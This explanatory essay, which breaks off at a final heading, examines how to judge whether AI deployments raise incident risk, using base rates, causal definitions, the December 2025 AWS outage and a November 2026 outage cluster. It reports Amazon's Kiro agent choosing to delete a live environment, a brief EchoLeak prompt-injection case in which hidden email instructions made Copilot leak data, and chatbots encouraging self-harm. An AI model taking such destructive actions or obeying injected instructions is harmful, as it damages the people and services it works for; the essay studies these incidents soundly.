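# Inferring whether an AI deployment raised risk from a handful of incidents

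## What is being asked when an AI deployment is blamed for a failure

Many organisations now give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions themselves, such as running commands or changing files, as well as producing text. When a few conspicuous failures follow, managers, journalists and regulators have to judge whether the AI made failure more likely, usually from very few incidents, such as four outages or even one. Epidemiologists and courts have long faced the same difficulty with drugs, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

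The argument tends to start from a single event. In December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, people familiar with the matter said engineers had let the AI coding tool Kiro make the changes that led to the interruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the event user error. Even settling that dispute beyond doubt would not show whether Amazon's services fail more often now that its engineers use such tools.

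### Two questions

People often confuse whether the AI caused an incident with whether deploying it made incidents more likely. The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 database changes a year, of which ten on average cause an outage, and the average falls to four when an agent takes over the work. In one of those four, the agent misreads a name and deletes a table that any member of staff would have left alone. The AI caused that outage, even though deploying it made outages rarer. At a second company, the average rises from ten to fifteen after the agent arrives, so deploying it raised the risk by half. But when investigators pick one of the fifteen outages, they trace it to a failed power supply, which the AI had no part in. AI can also contribute to a failure indirectly. The US director of national intelligence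 attributed a November 2026 outage at the National Security Agency to the patching of security flaws, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that AI had helped to find those flaws.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, call the question about a single case "causes of effects" and the general question "effects of causes". *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the difference with Ann, who has a headache. Before she takes an aspirin, she wants to know what it would do. Once she has taken it and feels better, she may wonder whether the aspirin was the reason. Most scientific work is about effects of causes, while legal questions are mostly about causes of effects.

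Courts sometimes need answers to both questions. Dawid and Musio describe a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to establish first that the drug can cause diabetes and then that it had done so in the individual cases. The court found the general claim unproven for the three lower doses and arguable only for the highest. It also found the individual claim unproven for the two women whose cases it examined. Public argument about AI tends to go in the opposite order, from one vivid case to a general conclusion. If an agent caused one outage, it does follow that agents can cause outages, which is a weaker general claim like the one the plaintiffs had to establish. But it doesn't follow that deploying agents increases the number of outages, because the agent may also have prevented some.

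*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) describes an invented lawsuit in which each side addresses a different one of the two questions. Mr. A died after taking a drug. The manufacturer cites an experiment in which 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it, a small increase. The plaintiff replies that an average over all patients is little evidence about a man who chose the drug himself and died.

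Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not. If the drug had not been available, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died, at the experiment's rate of 14 per 1,000. The people who avoided the drug already account for all 28 deaths, so none of the people who took it would have died without it, and the drug killed the two who did die. If the figures are exact, the drug killed Mr. A, as the plaintiff claims, even though its average effect is small, as the manufacturer claims.

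### The basic terms

An *incident* is a recorded failure that caused harm or disruption. The definition has to stay fixed during counting, and its breadth matters because a narrow kind of failure can become more common while the broad total stays the same. Dawid and Musio recall the worry in March 2021 about blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Clots in general were less common among vaccinated people than in the general population. Attention then moved to one rare form of clot, and the comparison had to start again for that form.

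*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It can be measured in months of operation, software changes or miles driven, and the choice has consequences discussed below. The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure. A firm that had six outages in 24 months while shipping 12,000 changes has a rate of one every four months, or one per 2,000 changes.

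The *base rate* is the incident rate expected without the AI deployment. The *rate ratio* is the rate with the AI divided by the base rate. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 2 means incidents happen twice as often with the AI, and 0.5 means half as often.

The base rate rests on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had the organisation not deployed the AI. Lawyers apply the idea to single cases as the "but for" test: but for the drug, would this woman have developed diabetes? No one can observe the answer, and Dawid and Musio point out that even the question needs more detail than it seems to. It could mean without the drug altogether or without the higher dose, and without all three years of treatment or without only the third. An outage involving an agent raises the same problem. The alternative might be an engineer making the same change by hand, the same agent with narrower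 permissions, or nobody making the change at all. People who assume different alternatives can agree on every fact of the outage and still disagree about whether the AI caused it.

The general question is easier in this respect because an analyst can estimate a base rate from other periods or other firms. Dawid and Musio even argue that studying the effects of causes does not require counterfactuals at all. But answering the general question does require enough incidents to tell a change in the rate from luck.

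### How much luck to expect

The usual yardstick for luck is the Poisson distribution. Suppose incidents arrive one at a time, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Write λ (lambda) for the number to expect in some stretch of activity, which is the incident rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of seeing exactly k incidents is then

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

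For a firm that averages two outages a year, λ is 2. The formula gives a 13.5% chance of a year with no outages, 27% for one, 27% for two, 18% for three and 14% for four or more. So even if its systems never change, the firm will have a year with at least four outages about once every seven years, and a year with none about as often. Someone who introduced a new tool just before either kind of year would be tempted to blame or credit the tool for the result.

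Luck matters most when few incidents are expected. A Poisson count typically varies around its average by the square root of that average. With 100 incidents expected, that is 10, or 10% of the expected number. With two expected, it is about 1.4, or 70%.

Incidents do not always fit the formula's assumptions. A hurried repair can set off the next outage, and one faulty component can take down three services in a week. Counts then vary more than the formula predicts, and an analyst who relies on it will overestimate how surprising a bad run is.

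### Total effect and per-change effect

Even a rate ratio known exactly is ambiguous until we specify whether the rate is per month or per change. Suppose a firm ships 1,000 software changes a month and one in 2,000 causes an outage, so it expects six outages a year. It then adopts coding agents and ships 3,000 changes a month, each exactly as risky as before, so it expects 18. The rate ratio is 3 if outages are counted per month and 1 if they are counted per change.

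Both figures are correct. The *total effect* is the whole change in incidents that the deployment causes, including the incidents that come from its producing more activity. The *per-change effect* is the difference in risk between one AI-assisted change and one comparable change made without AI. An engineer deciding whether an agent should make the next change needs the per-change effect. Customers live with the total effect; it is no comfort to someone locked out of an account three times as often that each change was as safe as ever. (A full reckoning would also count what the extra changes were worth.)

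Dividing outages by changes is a fair correction for a busier firm if the firm would have become busier anyway. If the agents made it busier, the volume of changes is what epidemiologists call a mediator, a step on the path by which the cause has its effect, and correcting for it removes part of the effect being measured. As Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null*, the corrected estimate is exactly zero if the whole effect runs through the mediator, as with the 18 outages above. If the effect through the mediator is opposite in direction to the rest of the effect, the correction can exaggerate the overall effect or even reverse its sign. In their simulated data, more education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but the apparent increase was 13 points after adjustment for smoking, which education makes less common.

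Coding agents could make each patch safer and still increase the total number of failures. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) compares code patches by agents and by people, looking for potential breaking changes, which are edits that could stop other software from working. It found them in 3.45% of 23,333 agent patches and 7.40% of 36,991 human patches. If we take those rates at face value, a firm that moved all its work to agents and tripled its output would ship about 40% more breaking changes than before, even though each patch was less than half as likely to contain one. The total would exceed the old level once output grew to a little over twice the old volume.

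This arithmetic is rough, because a potential breaking change may never cause an outage and people may give agents different work from what they do themselves. But volume has grown on this scale in practice. Monthly merged changes at Spotify more than doubled with AI-assisted development, and the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls as a result (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math* (Smith, 2026) reports that developers and their agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, which was more than five times the previous year's total.

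A higher volume of changes can also raise risk in a way that a comparison of AI-assisted and human changes will miss. If reviewers have three times as much to read, they may approve more mistakes of every kind, including those in code that people wrote. Both groups of changes then become riskier, so the total risk rises while the gap between the groups stays the same.

### From incidents to reports

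Outsiders seldom see incidents directly. They see reports, and reports depend on one more thing:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

The *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident that happened is noticed, attributed to AI and recorded. If reports triple, exposure may have tripled, each unit of activity may have become three times as dangerous, or journalists may have become three times as likely to write up a failure and mention AI. All three may also have grown by about 44%, since 1.44 × 1.44 × 1.44 is roughly 3. We cannot distinguish these cases from the count alone. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three factors and, for self-driving cars, measures exposure with California's records of autonomous miles driven, but most AI systems have no comparable record.

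Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors in a harder case: conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 because exposure tripled, even though the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. This is the same distinction as the one between the per-change effect and the total effect.

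Over the same two years, the matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, rose sixfold, from two to twelve. The estimates are shaky because they apply figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, they gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had not, and 32% to there being no clear trend to classify.

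### An example to carry forward

The table below shows data for an invented firm that adopts coding agents at the start of month 13. The numbers are about the size that people argue over in practice, and every method of inference uses the same data.

| | Before the agents | With the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 1 to 12 | 13 to 18 |
| Severe outages | 1 | 4 |
| When they happened | month 7 | months 13, 15, 16 and 18 |
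| Changes shipped per month | the old volume | three times the old volume |

Exposure can therefore be measured in two ways. In time, it is 12 months before and 6 months after. In changes, with one month at the old volume as the unit, it is 12 units before and 18 after. Who or what made the changes behind the five outages is unspecified, as is anything else that may have happened at the firm around month 13.

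## What one investigated incident can show

An investigation can supply what that table leaves out, such as who or what made the change behind an outage and why nothing stopped it. People who agree on most of these details can still disagree about the cause. Amazon and the employees who spoke to the press about the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, agree on most of what happened but disagree about whether AI caused it.

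### Two accounts of the outage

In the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, four people familiar with the matter said AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to explore their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. Amazon would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed it. Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

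Amazon told the newspaper that both events were "user error, not AI error". The engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected", which the company called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It said that Kiro, by default, requests authorisation before taking any action. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

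On 20 February, Amazon also published a reply on its website, tracing the event to "a misconfigured role", meaning a set of permissions that someone had set up wrongly. Amazon said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

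The two sides also describe the scale differently. Amazon said in a statement for The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* that the disruption was in one of its two regions in mainland China, which sounds larger than one of 39 regions. Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer went down for all of mainland China, but gives no source.

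Few other facts are in dispute. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, and the employees' account includes the permissions and the missing approval. In its published reply, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon and the employees mostly disagree about which of these factors to call the cause.

### Three candidate causes

The candidate causes of the outage are the agent's decision to delete the environment, the engineer's overly broad permissions and the missing second approval. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits. Under this test, a candidate is a cause if the outage would not have happened without it, with the other two still in place.

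Suppose any one of three changes would have prevented the outage: Kiro repairing the environment in place, narrower permissions blocking the deletion, or a second engineer reading the plan and stopping it. The outage then had at least three causes. Showing that the permissions were one of them doesn't clear the agent, so "user error, not AI" is a false choice. Blaming only the agent, as in the Engadget headline *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, also leaves out the other causes.

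Whether all three pass depends on details that are not public. For example, a hurried reviewer might have approved the deletion, in which case the missing review made no difference. The answer also depends on the alternative we assume. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) includes the alternative in its definition, so a cause is always one thing *rather than* another. The outage happened because Kiro deleted the environment rather than repairing it. Giving the task to Kiro rather than to an engineer caused the outage only if the engineer would have done something less destructive. Amazon's remark about manual action concerns this second comparison, but Amazon claimed only that an engineer *could* have made the same mistake. To rule out the choice of Kiro as a cause, Amazon would have to show that the engineer *would* have made it.

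### When the but-for test fails

The but-for test can fail when a second cause would have produced the same outcome anyway. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, her throw fails the test even though it caused the bottle to break.

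If an old clean-up script had been due to delete the same environment a minute later, the outage would have happened without Kiro, even though it was Kiro that deleted the environment. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In *overdetermination*, two causes both operate and either would have been enough, as when lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a forest. If two misconfigured roles had each allowed the deletion, correcting only one would not have prevented it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that the simple test fails in both situations because changing any single candidate cause leaves the outcome the same.

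Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of particular events, that handles these cases. In Halpern's simplified version of 2015, X caused Y if three conditions hold:

1. X and Y both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that Y would not have happened if X had been different and those facts had stayed as they actually were.
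3. X contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire, but dropping it and sneezing is not a separate cause.)

In the example with the script, the script never deleted anything because Kiro had already deleted the environment. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Kiro's deletion, the environment survives, so Kiro's deletion caused the outage. The script was not a cause, because Kiro's deletion would still have taken the service down if someone had cancelled the script. When two roles are misconfigured, neither is a cause alone, but changing both would have prevented the outage, so the pair is the cause and each role is part of it.

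If the set of facts in the second condition is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test. Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition. In the simple story, the outage needed the deletion, the permissions and the missing review, so all three remain causes.

People who accept this definition can still disagree about what caused an incident. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a model of how the world works, so the disagreement may be about the model, such as whether reviewers catch every deletion or only half. Philosophers also dispute the definition itself. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls this family of definitions by far the most influential, mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account, and proposes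 an alternative. Even with a better definition, we still would not know how often agents cause outages.

### Could a person have made the same mistake?

Amazon is surely right that a person could have deleted the environment. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* concedes this but replies that "they didn't". Neither point shows whether using agents makes such deletions more common.

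Suppose engineers delete a live environment by mistake once in 10,000 maintenance tasks. Amazon's statement that the same issue can occur with manual action would then be true whether agents make the mistake once in 1,000 tasks or once in 100,000, and the December outage is compatible with both rates.

Calling the AI's involvement a coincidence is also a claim about numbers. If agents make 60% of the changes to live systems and are exactly as risky as people, they will be involved in about 60% of the outages that changes cause. If they make only 2% of the changes, there is only about a 10% chance that even one of five such outages will involve them. The Financial Times reported a target for 80% of Amazon's developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, but that says little about the share of changes that agents make to live systems. Amazon gave no such share when it replied, nor any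 error rates to support its statement about mistakes. (In March 2026, Amazon again blamed user error for an outage involving AI tools, this time on its shopping site.)

The new safeguards are weak evidence too, because a company might well introduce peer review after a purely human mistake. The Decoder argued that introducing the safeguards only after the incidents "sits uneasily" with Amazon's claim of user error. The change suggests that Amazon thought a second reader could have stopped the deletion. That supports counting the missing review among the causes, but it does not help separate the engineer's part from the agent's.

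### The probability of necessity

If we knew how much the AI changed the incident rate, we could estimate the chance that it was responsible for a particular incident. *Probabilities of Causation* calls this the *probability of necessity*, the probability that an incident would not have happened without the AI, given that the AI was in use and the incident happened.

Suppose that in 1,000 comparable tasks, eight lead to an outage with the AI and four would have done so without it. Assume for now that the AI never prevents an outage that would have happened without it. The four are then among the eight. They would have happened anyway, while the other four happened only because of the AI. If we pick one of the eight at random, the chance that it needed the AI is 4/8, or one half. Writing RR for the rate ratio, the general formula is

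probability of necessity = (rate with AI − rate without AI) / rate with AI = (RR − 1) / RR

A ratio of 2 gives one half, and a ratio of 8 gives seven eighths.

The invented firm had four outages in its six months with agents. At the old monthly rate it would have expected half an outage, so the ratio of actual to expected outages is 8 and the probability of necessity is 7/8. At the old rate per change it would have expected 1.5 outages, which lowers the ratio to about 2.7 and the probability to 5/8. The second probability is right only if the firm would have become busier without the agents. Both calculations treat the observed rates as exact, but five outages are too few to justify that.

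The formula also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI prevents no outages. If it prevented three of the four outages that would have happened in the 1,000 tasks without it, only one of the eight that happened with it would have happened anyway. The probability of necessity would then be 7/8, even though the ratio is still 2. *Probabilities of Causation* shows that, without this assumption, the formula gives only the minimum probability of necessity, and the maximum is usually 1.

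Courts have often required a ratio above 2 before holding someone responsible, because the harm then more likely than not would not have happened without the exposure. The formula gives only a minimum probability, so a ratio below 2 does not show that the harm would probably have happened anyway. Even a deployment that makes outages rarer overall can cause a particular one.

The second assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that the work done with AI and the work done without it do not differ in any other way that affects risk. Engineers may give agents the routine tasks, for example. Suppose agents cause two outages per 1,000 routine tasks. People cause four per 1,000 on the harder tasks they keep, but would cause only one per 1,000 on the routine tasks. The apparent risk ratio is 0.5, but the ratio for the routine tasks is 2.

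Confounding can also make the AI's role look larger than it was. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that engineers had blamed job cuts for a rise in incidents needing a rapid response, a claim Amazon disputed. If a company cuts staff while it introduces agents, some of the outages that follow may be due to the cuts.

A single case doesn't provide a rate to put into the formula. But investigators can often say something about the agent's action, as distinct from the decision to deploy it. Suppose Cost Explorer fails on one ordinary day in 1,000 and almost always fails when something deletes its environment. The ratio for a deletion is about 1,000, and the probability that the deletion was necessary for the outage is 99.9%. If the service failed on one ordinary day in 100, that probability would still be 99%, so a rough guess at the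 background rate is enough.

*Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events* (Haghighat and Janzing, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. When an event is rare, anything that could have produced it is rare too, and a second such cause is unlikely to have been present at the same time. Investigators can therefore be almost certain that a deletion caused an outage without knowing whether agents delete things more often than engineers do.

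### What a single case establishes

One case is enough to prove that something can happen. If the employees' account is right, an agent with an engineer's permissions can take down a live service by choosing a destructive repair, and Kiro's default request for authorisation does not rule this out. Investigators can also learn from the case which steps led to the failure and which safeguards should have stopped them.

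What one investigated incident shows is often enough to act on. A company can narrow a role's permissions or require a second approval without knowing whether agents are riskier than people, because both measures also protect against human mistakes. It can also check which other agents work under the same role and could fail in the same way.

Even investigating every outage would not reveal the total effect, because the outages that agents prevent leave nothing to investigate.

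### Investigating an agent

The public accounts of the AWS outage omit much of what an investigator would want to know. They do not explain what task the engineer gave Kiro, whether Kiro requested authorisation, or why recovery took 13 hours. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for answering such questions, modelled partly on accident investigation in aviation. They distinguish three kinds of factors:

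- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the AI model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, false information or a tool that gives the agent more access than it needs.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action correctly. The label does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

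The table applies the framework to some possible explanations of an outage like Amazon's.

| Kind of factor | Possible explanation | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding failed to request authorisation | Scaffolding logs, settings and change history |
| Contextual | The role allowed more than the task required | The engineer's instructions and the permissions in force |
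| Cognitive (understanding) | The agent failed to recognise that customers were using the environment | Everything the agent read, and its written reasoning |
| Cognitive (decision) | The agent recognised this but still preferred deletion to repair | Its written reasoning and its sequence of actions |

The two cognitive errors could cause the same deletion but call for different remedies. Better labelling of live systems might prevent the first but not the second. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

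An agent's written reasoning can help investigators tell such explanations apart, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Investigators therefore also need the complete inputs and outputs of each component, with timestamps, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Developers may not keep these records for long. In 2025, Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. If investigators start two months after an outage, the most useful evidence might be gone.

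With the exact model version, its settings and the original inputs, investigators can try to reconstruct the incident. They could run the agent 100 times from the same starting point, in a copy of the system, and count how often it chose deletion. They could also give engineers the same problem and compare how often they chose deletion. This would give an estimate of the agent's relative risk, but only for that situation. It would be a poor guide to the agent's overall risk, since investigators would have picked the situation because the agent had failed in it.

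### Testing the chain of events

An investigation usually produces a story in which one event leads to another. Haghighat and Janzing propose measuring how well such a story explains a rare event by how much of the event's improbability remains given the proposed root causes.

Their worked example has four unnamed events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. We can fill them in with an outage like Amazon's:

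1. An engineer's role is too broad (probability 1 in 1,000).
2. The agent inherits the role (certain, given the first event).
3. The agent decides to delete the environment (1 in 1,000, given the second).
4. Nobody stops the deletion, and the service fails (1 in 100, given the third).

The whole chain has a probability of 1 in 100 million, which has eight zeros. Given the broad role and the agent's decision, the rest of the chain has a probability of 1 in 100, which has two zeros. These two root causes therefore account for six of the eight zeros, and the explanation scores 6/8, or 0.75. The role alone ("user error") and the agent's decision alone ("AI error") would each score 3/8, so on these numbers they are equally incomplete explanations.

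The result changes if broad roles are normal at the company, because the first event is then certain and the chain has a probability of 1 in 100,000. In that case the role explains nothing, and the agent's decision scores 3/5. Investigators need data from days when nothing failed to know which version applies, so even this way of explaining a single outage relies on base rates.

Haghighat and Janzing also used the score to find a weak link in a story. They asked a language model to describe how someone might become homeless, and it produced a chain that ran from schizophrenia through job losses and eviction to a lack of family support and life on the streets. In separate conversations, they asked the same model how likely each event was to cause the next. It gave only a 5% chance that eviction would lead to having no family support, and the whole chain scored about 0.29. Investigators could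 check an outage report the same way, by asking how often each step follows from the one before. A high score would not prove the story true, because the assumed causal links might still be wrong.

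## Counting incidents against a base rate

Finding out whether outages have become more common requires counting them over a period of activity and comparing the count with the number expected without the AI. Drug-safety specialists call this *observed-versus-expected analysis* and rely on it when a new vaccine reaches millions of people within weeks.

### Observed and expected cases

Some people will fall ill soon after an injection whatever the vaccine does, because people fall ill every week. Analysts therefore calculate the expected number of cases, λ in the Poisson formula, by multiplying the number of people vaccinated by the length of time in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the illness and by the illness's usual rate. They then calculate how often chance alone would produce at least as many cases as they observed.

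On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. About 6.8 million people had received it. Six of them, all women aged 18 to 48, had developed a clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low level of platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. Their symptoms began within two weeks of vaccination. Following 6.8 million people for two weeks each gives about 260,000 years of exposure. (This is somewhat too high, since many had received the vaccine only days before.)

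Estimates of how often people normally develop this kind of clot ranged from about 2 to 16 cases per million people per year, so the expected number of cases was between 0.6 and 4. If 0.6 were expected, six or more cases would occur by chance about once in 30,000 times. If 4 were expected, that would happen more than one time in five, and the six cases might not have reflected any added risk.

The low platelets made the cases much more alarming, because this kind of clot seldom comes with them. If one in ten of these clots normally comes with low platelets, the expected number of cases is 0.4 even at the highest background rate, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 200,000. European regulators had already linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, so the narrow definition was not drawn from these cases. This matters because narrowing a definition after seeing the cases can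 make almost anything look rare.

By 23 April, when the agencies lifted the pause, they had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million recipients. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, a rate of about 7 per million vaccinated women in that group. Some of the new cases may have surfaced because doctors now knew what to look for, which would have made each case more likely to be reported.

The same method works for AI deployments if analysts have a fixed definition of an incident, a measure of exposure and a base rate from another source. They seldom have all three, though they nearly do for large internet outages.

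### Four large outages in a week

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) disrupted email, flights, bank payments and a classified network. Many people suspected that AI was involved.

The best available base rate comes from Downdetector, a website where people report outages of apps and services. Its owner, Ookla, defines a large outage as one that draws more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. Ookla's research director, Mark Giles, told Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, that Downdetector records a little more than one of these a week on average. It recorded four in the week the article covers. Giles thought the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence".

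If "a little more than one" means 1.1, the Poisson formula gives a 2.6% chance of four or more large outages in a given week. Over a year, we should therefore expect about 1.3 such weeks even if nothing about the internet changes.

The count looks even more ordinary over a longer window. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports three major outages in the 30 days to 16 November, compared with a typical five. Apple's outage on the 17th would bring the number to four, still slightly below average.

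Together, the two articles suggest that the busy week followed an unusually quiet spell. If Apple's was the only large outage on the 17th, Downdetector had counted none in the 24 days before the busy week, when it would normally have counted four. Under a Poisson model, the chance of that is 1.8%, so the quiet spell was at least as surprising as the cluster, but it made no headlines. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that no one notices when things go right.

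### When incidents cluster

Large outages do not appear to fit the Poisson formula's assumptions, based on Downdetector's own figures. At a mean of 1.1 large outages per week, weeks with more than four would occur only about 0.3 times a year. Gioino reports two such weeks in the past year, one of them Christmas week. If the assumptions held, only about 3% of years would contain two or more.

Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*. It arises partly because the rate changes over time. At Christmas, for instance, people set up new devices and crowd onto gaming services, and an outage at the games shop Steam on Christmas Eve 2025 was among the year's longest. It also arises because many companies depend on the same few suppliers, so one fault can cause several large outages.

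Analysts often model overdispersion with the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for how strongly the counts vary. Suppose the variance of the weekly count is twice its mean, rather than equal to it as in the Poisson distribution. The chance of four or more large outages in a week then rises from 2.6% to 7.3%, or nearly four weeks a year. The expected number of weeks a year with five or more rises to 1.9, close to the two that Downdetector recorded. The factor of two is a guess, since two weeks are too few to estimate it, but any overdispersion makes the November week less surprising.

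### Outages and complaints

Complaints give a much more dramatic picture than outages. Gioino reports that Downdetector received 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to 17 November, four times as many as in a typical week.

Most of the excess came from one failure. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, puts the US reports about Microsoft alone at 3.9 million. Without them the total would have been 2.5 million, about 1.6 times a typical week. Chase's outage drew about 90,000 reports and Apple's about 81,000, yet each counts as one large outage, as Microsoft's does. The number of reports depends mainly on how many customers a company has and how long the outage affects them, so it measures harm reasonably well but is a poor guide to how often systems fail.

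People can also complain about services that are working. Kehoe notes that reports about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level during Microsoft's outage, probably because emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed Gmail. On 17 November, Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services, against 16 on a typical day. Because a single failure can set off flags at many services, including working ones, this is much weaker evidence of a bad day than it would be if the flags were independent.

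It is easy to confuse complaint counts with outage counts. Walker says the week to 16 November had the most outages in twelve months, but the supporting figure is for complaints, and according to Gioino, two other weeks had more large outages.

### Choosing the window after seeing the cluster

Downdetector's threshold existed before November, but most of the other counts came from people who had already seen the cluster. In *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts four major systems breaking in six days, while Nandlall (2026) counts twice as many in *Eight outages in six days*.

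The commentator Michael Sellers made a more serious attempt in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages* (2026). Sellers counted only significant disruptions at nationally important institutions, and counted each underlying fault once, however many services it affected. This gave eight incidents between 12 and 17 November, or nine including one at Amazon Web Services. Sellers also listed six-day periods from the previous 90 days and found no more than two incidents in any of them.

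That list contains seven incidents from 17 August to 11 November, or about half an incident per six days. At that rate, the Poisson formula gives a chance of about 1 in 400 million for nine incidents in six days. This figure is worthless because, although Sellers applied the same rules to both periods, three features of the comparison exaggerate the difference between them.

The six days run from the first failure in the cluster to the last, so the window is as short as it could be. The category is also loose enough to include whatever had just failed, such as a hotel chain's sign-in page and a spy agency's network. And people notice more outages once a big one has put them on edge, as the security journalist Zack Whittaker argues in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026). Whittaker points to a Microsoft 365 outage around the start of September that lasted longer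 than November's but attracted far less attention. Sellers's list omits that outage but includes a 90-minute delay at United because it fell within the six days.

The physics blog Of Particular Significance (2011) illustrates the general problem using shared birthdays. In a room of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 50%, but the chance that two were born on 1 January is a small fraction of a percent. Someone who finds a shared birthday and then calculates the odds for that particular date will greatly underestimate the chance of finding a match.

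We can make the same correction for outages. The chance of four or more large outages in a week chosen in advance is 2.6%. The chance that at least one of a year's 52 calendar weeks has four or more is 74%. If the seven days can start at any moment, the chance of finding four or more in some seven-day period that year is about 95%. These figures allow only for the choice of week, but people would have been just as struck by a run of failures at airlines alone, or banks, or hospitals.

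Flexible lists are also hard to refute. In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus withdrew the rail company Amtrak's problem from an earlier list because it had turned out to be a separate issue. But he had left two other outages off the list, and so concluded that "the larger point very much holds".

A cluster of incidents is still a good reason to start counting, but the count should cover the weeks that follow, using a definition of an incident and a threshold written down beforehand. If the analyst doesn't know when a suspected change happened, the analysis also has to account for the search for that date.

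### What officials and commentators said

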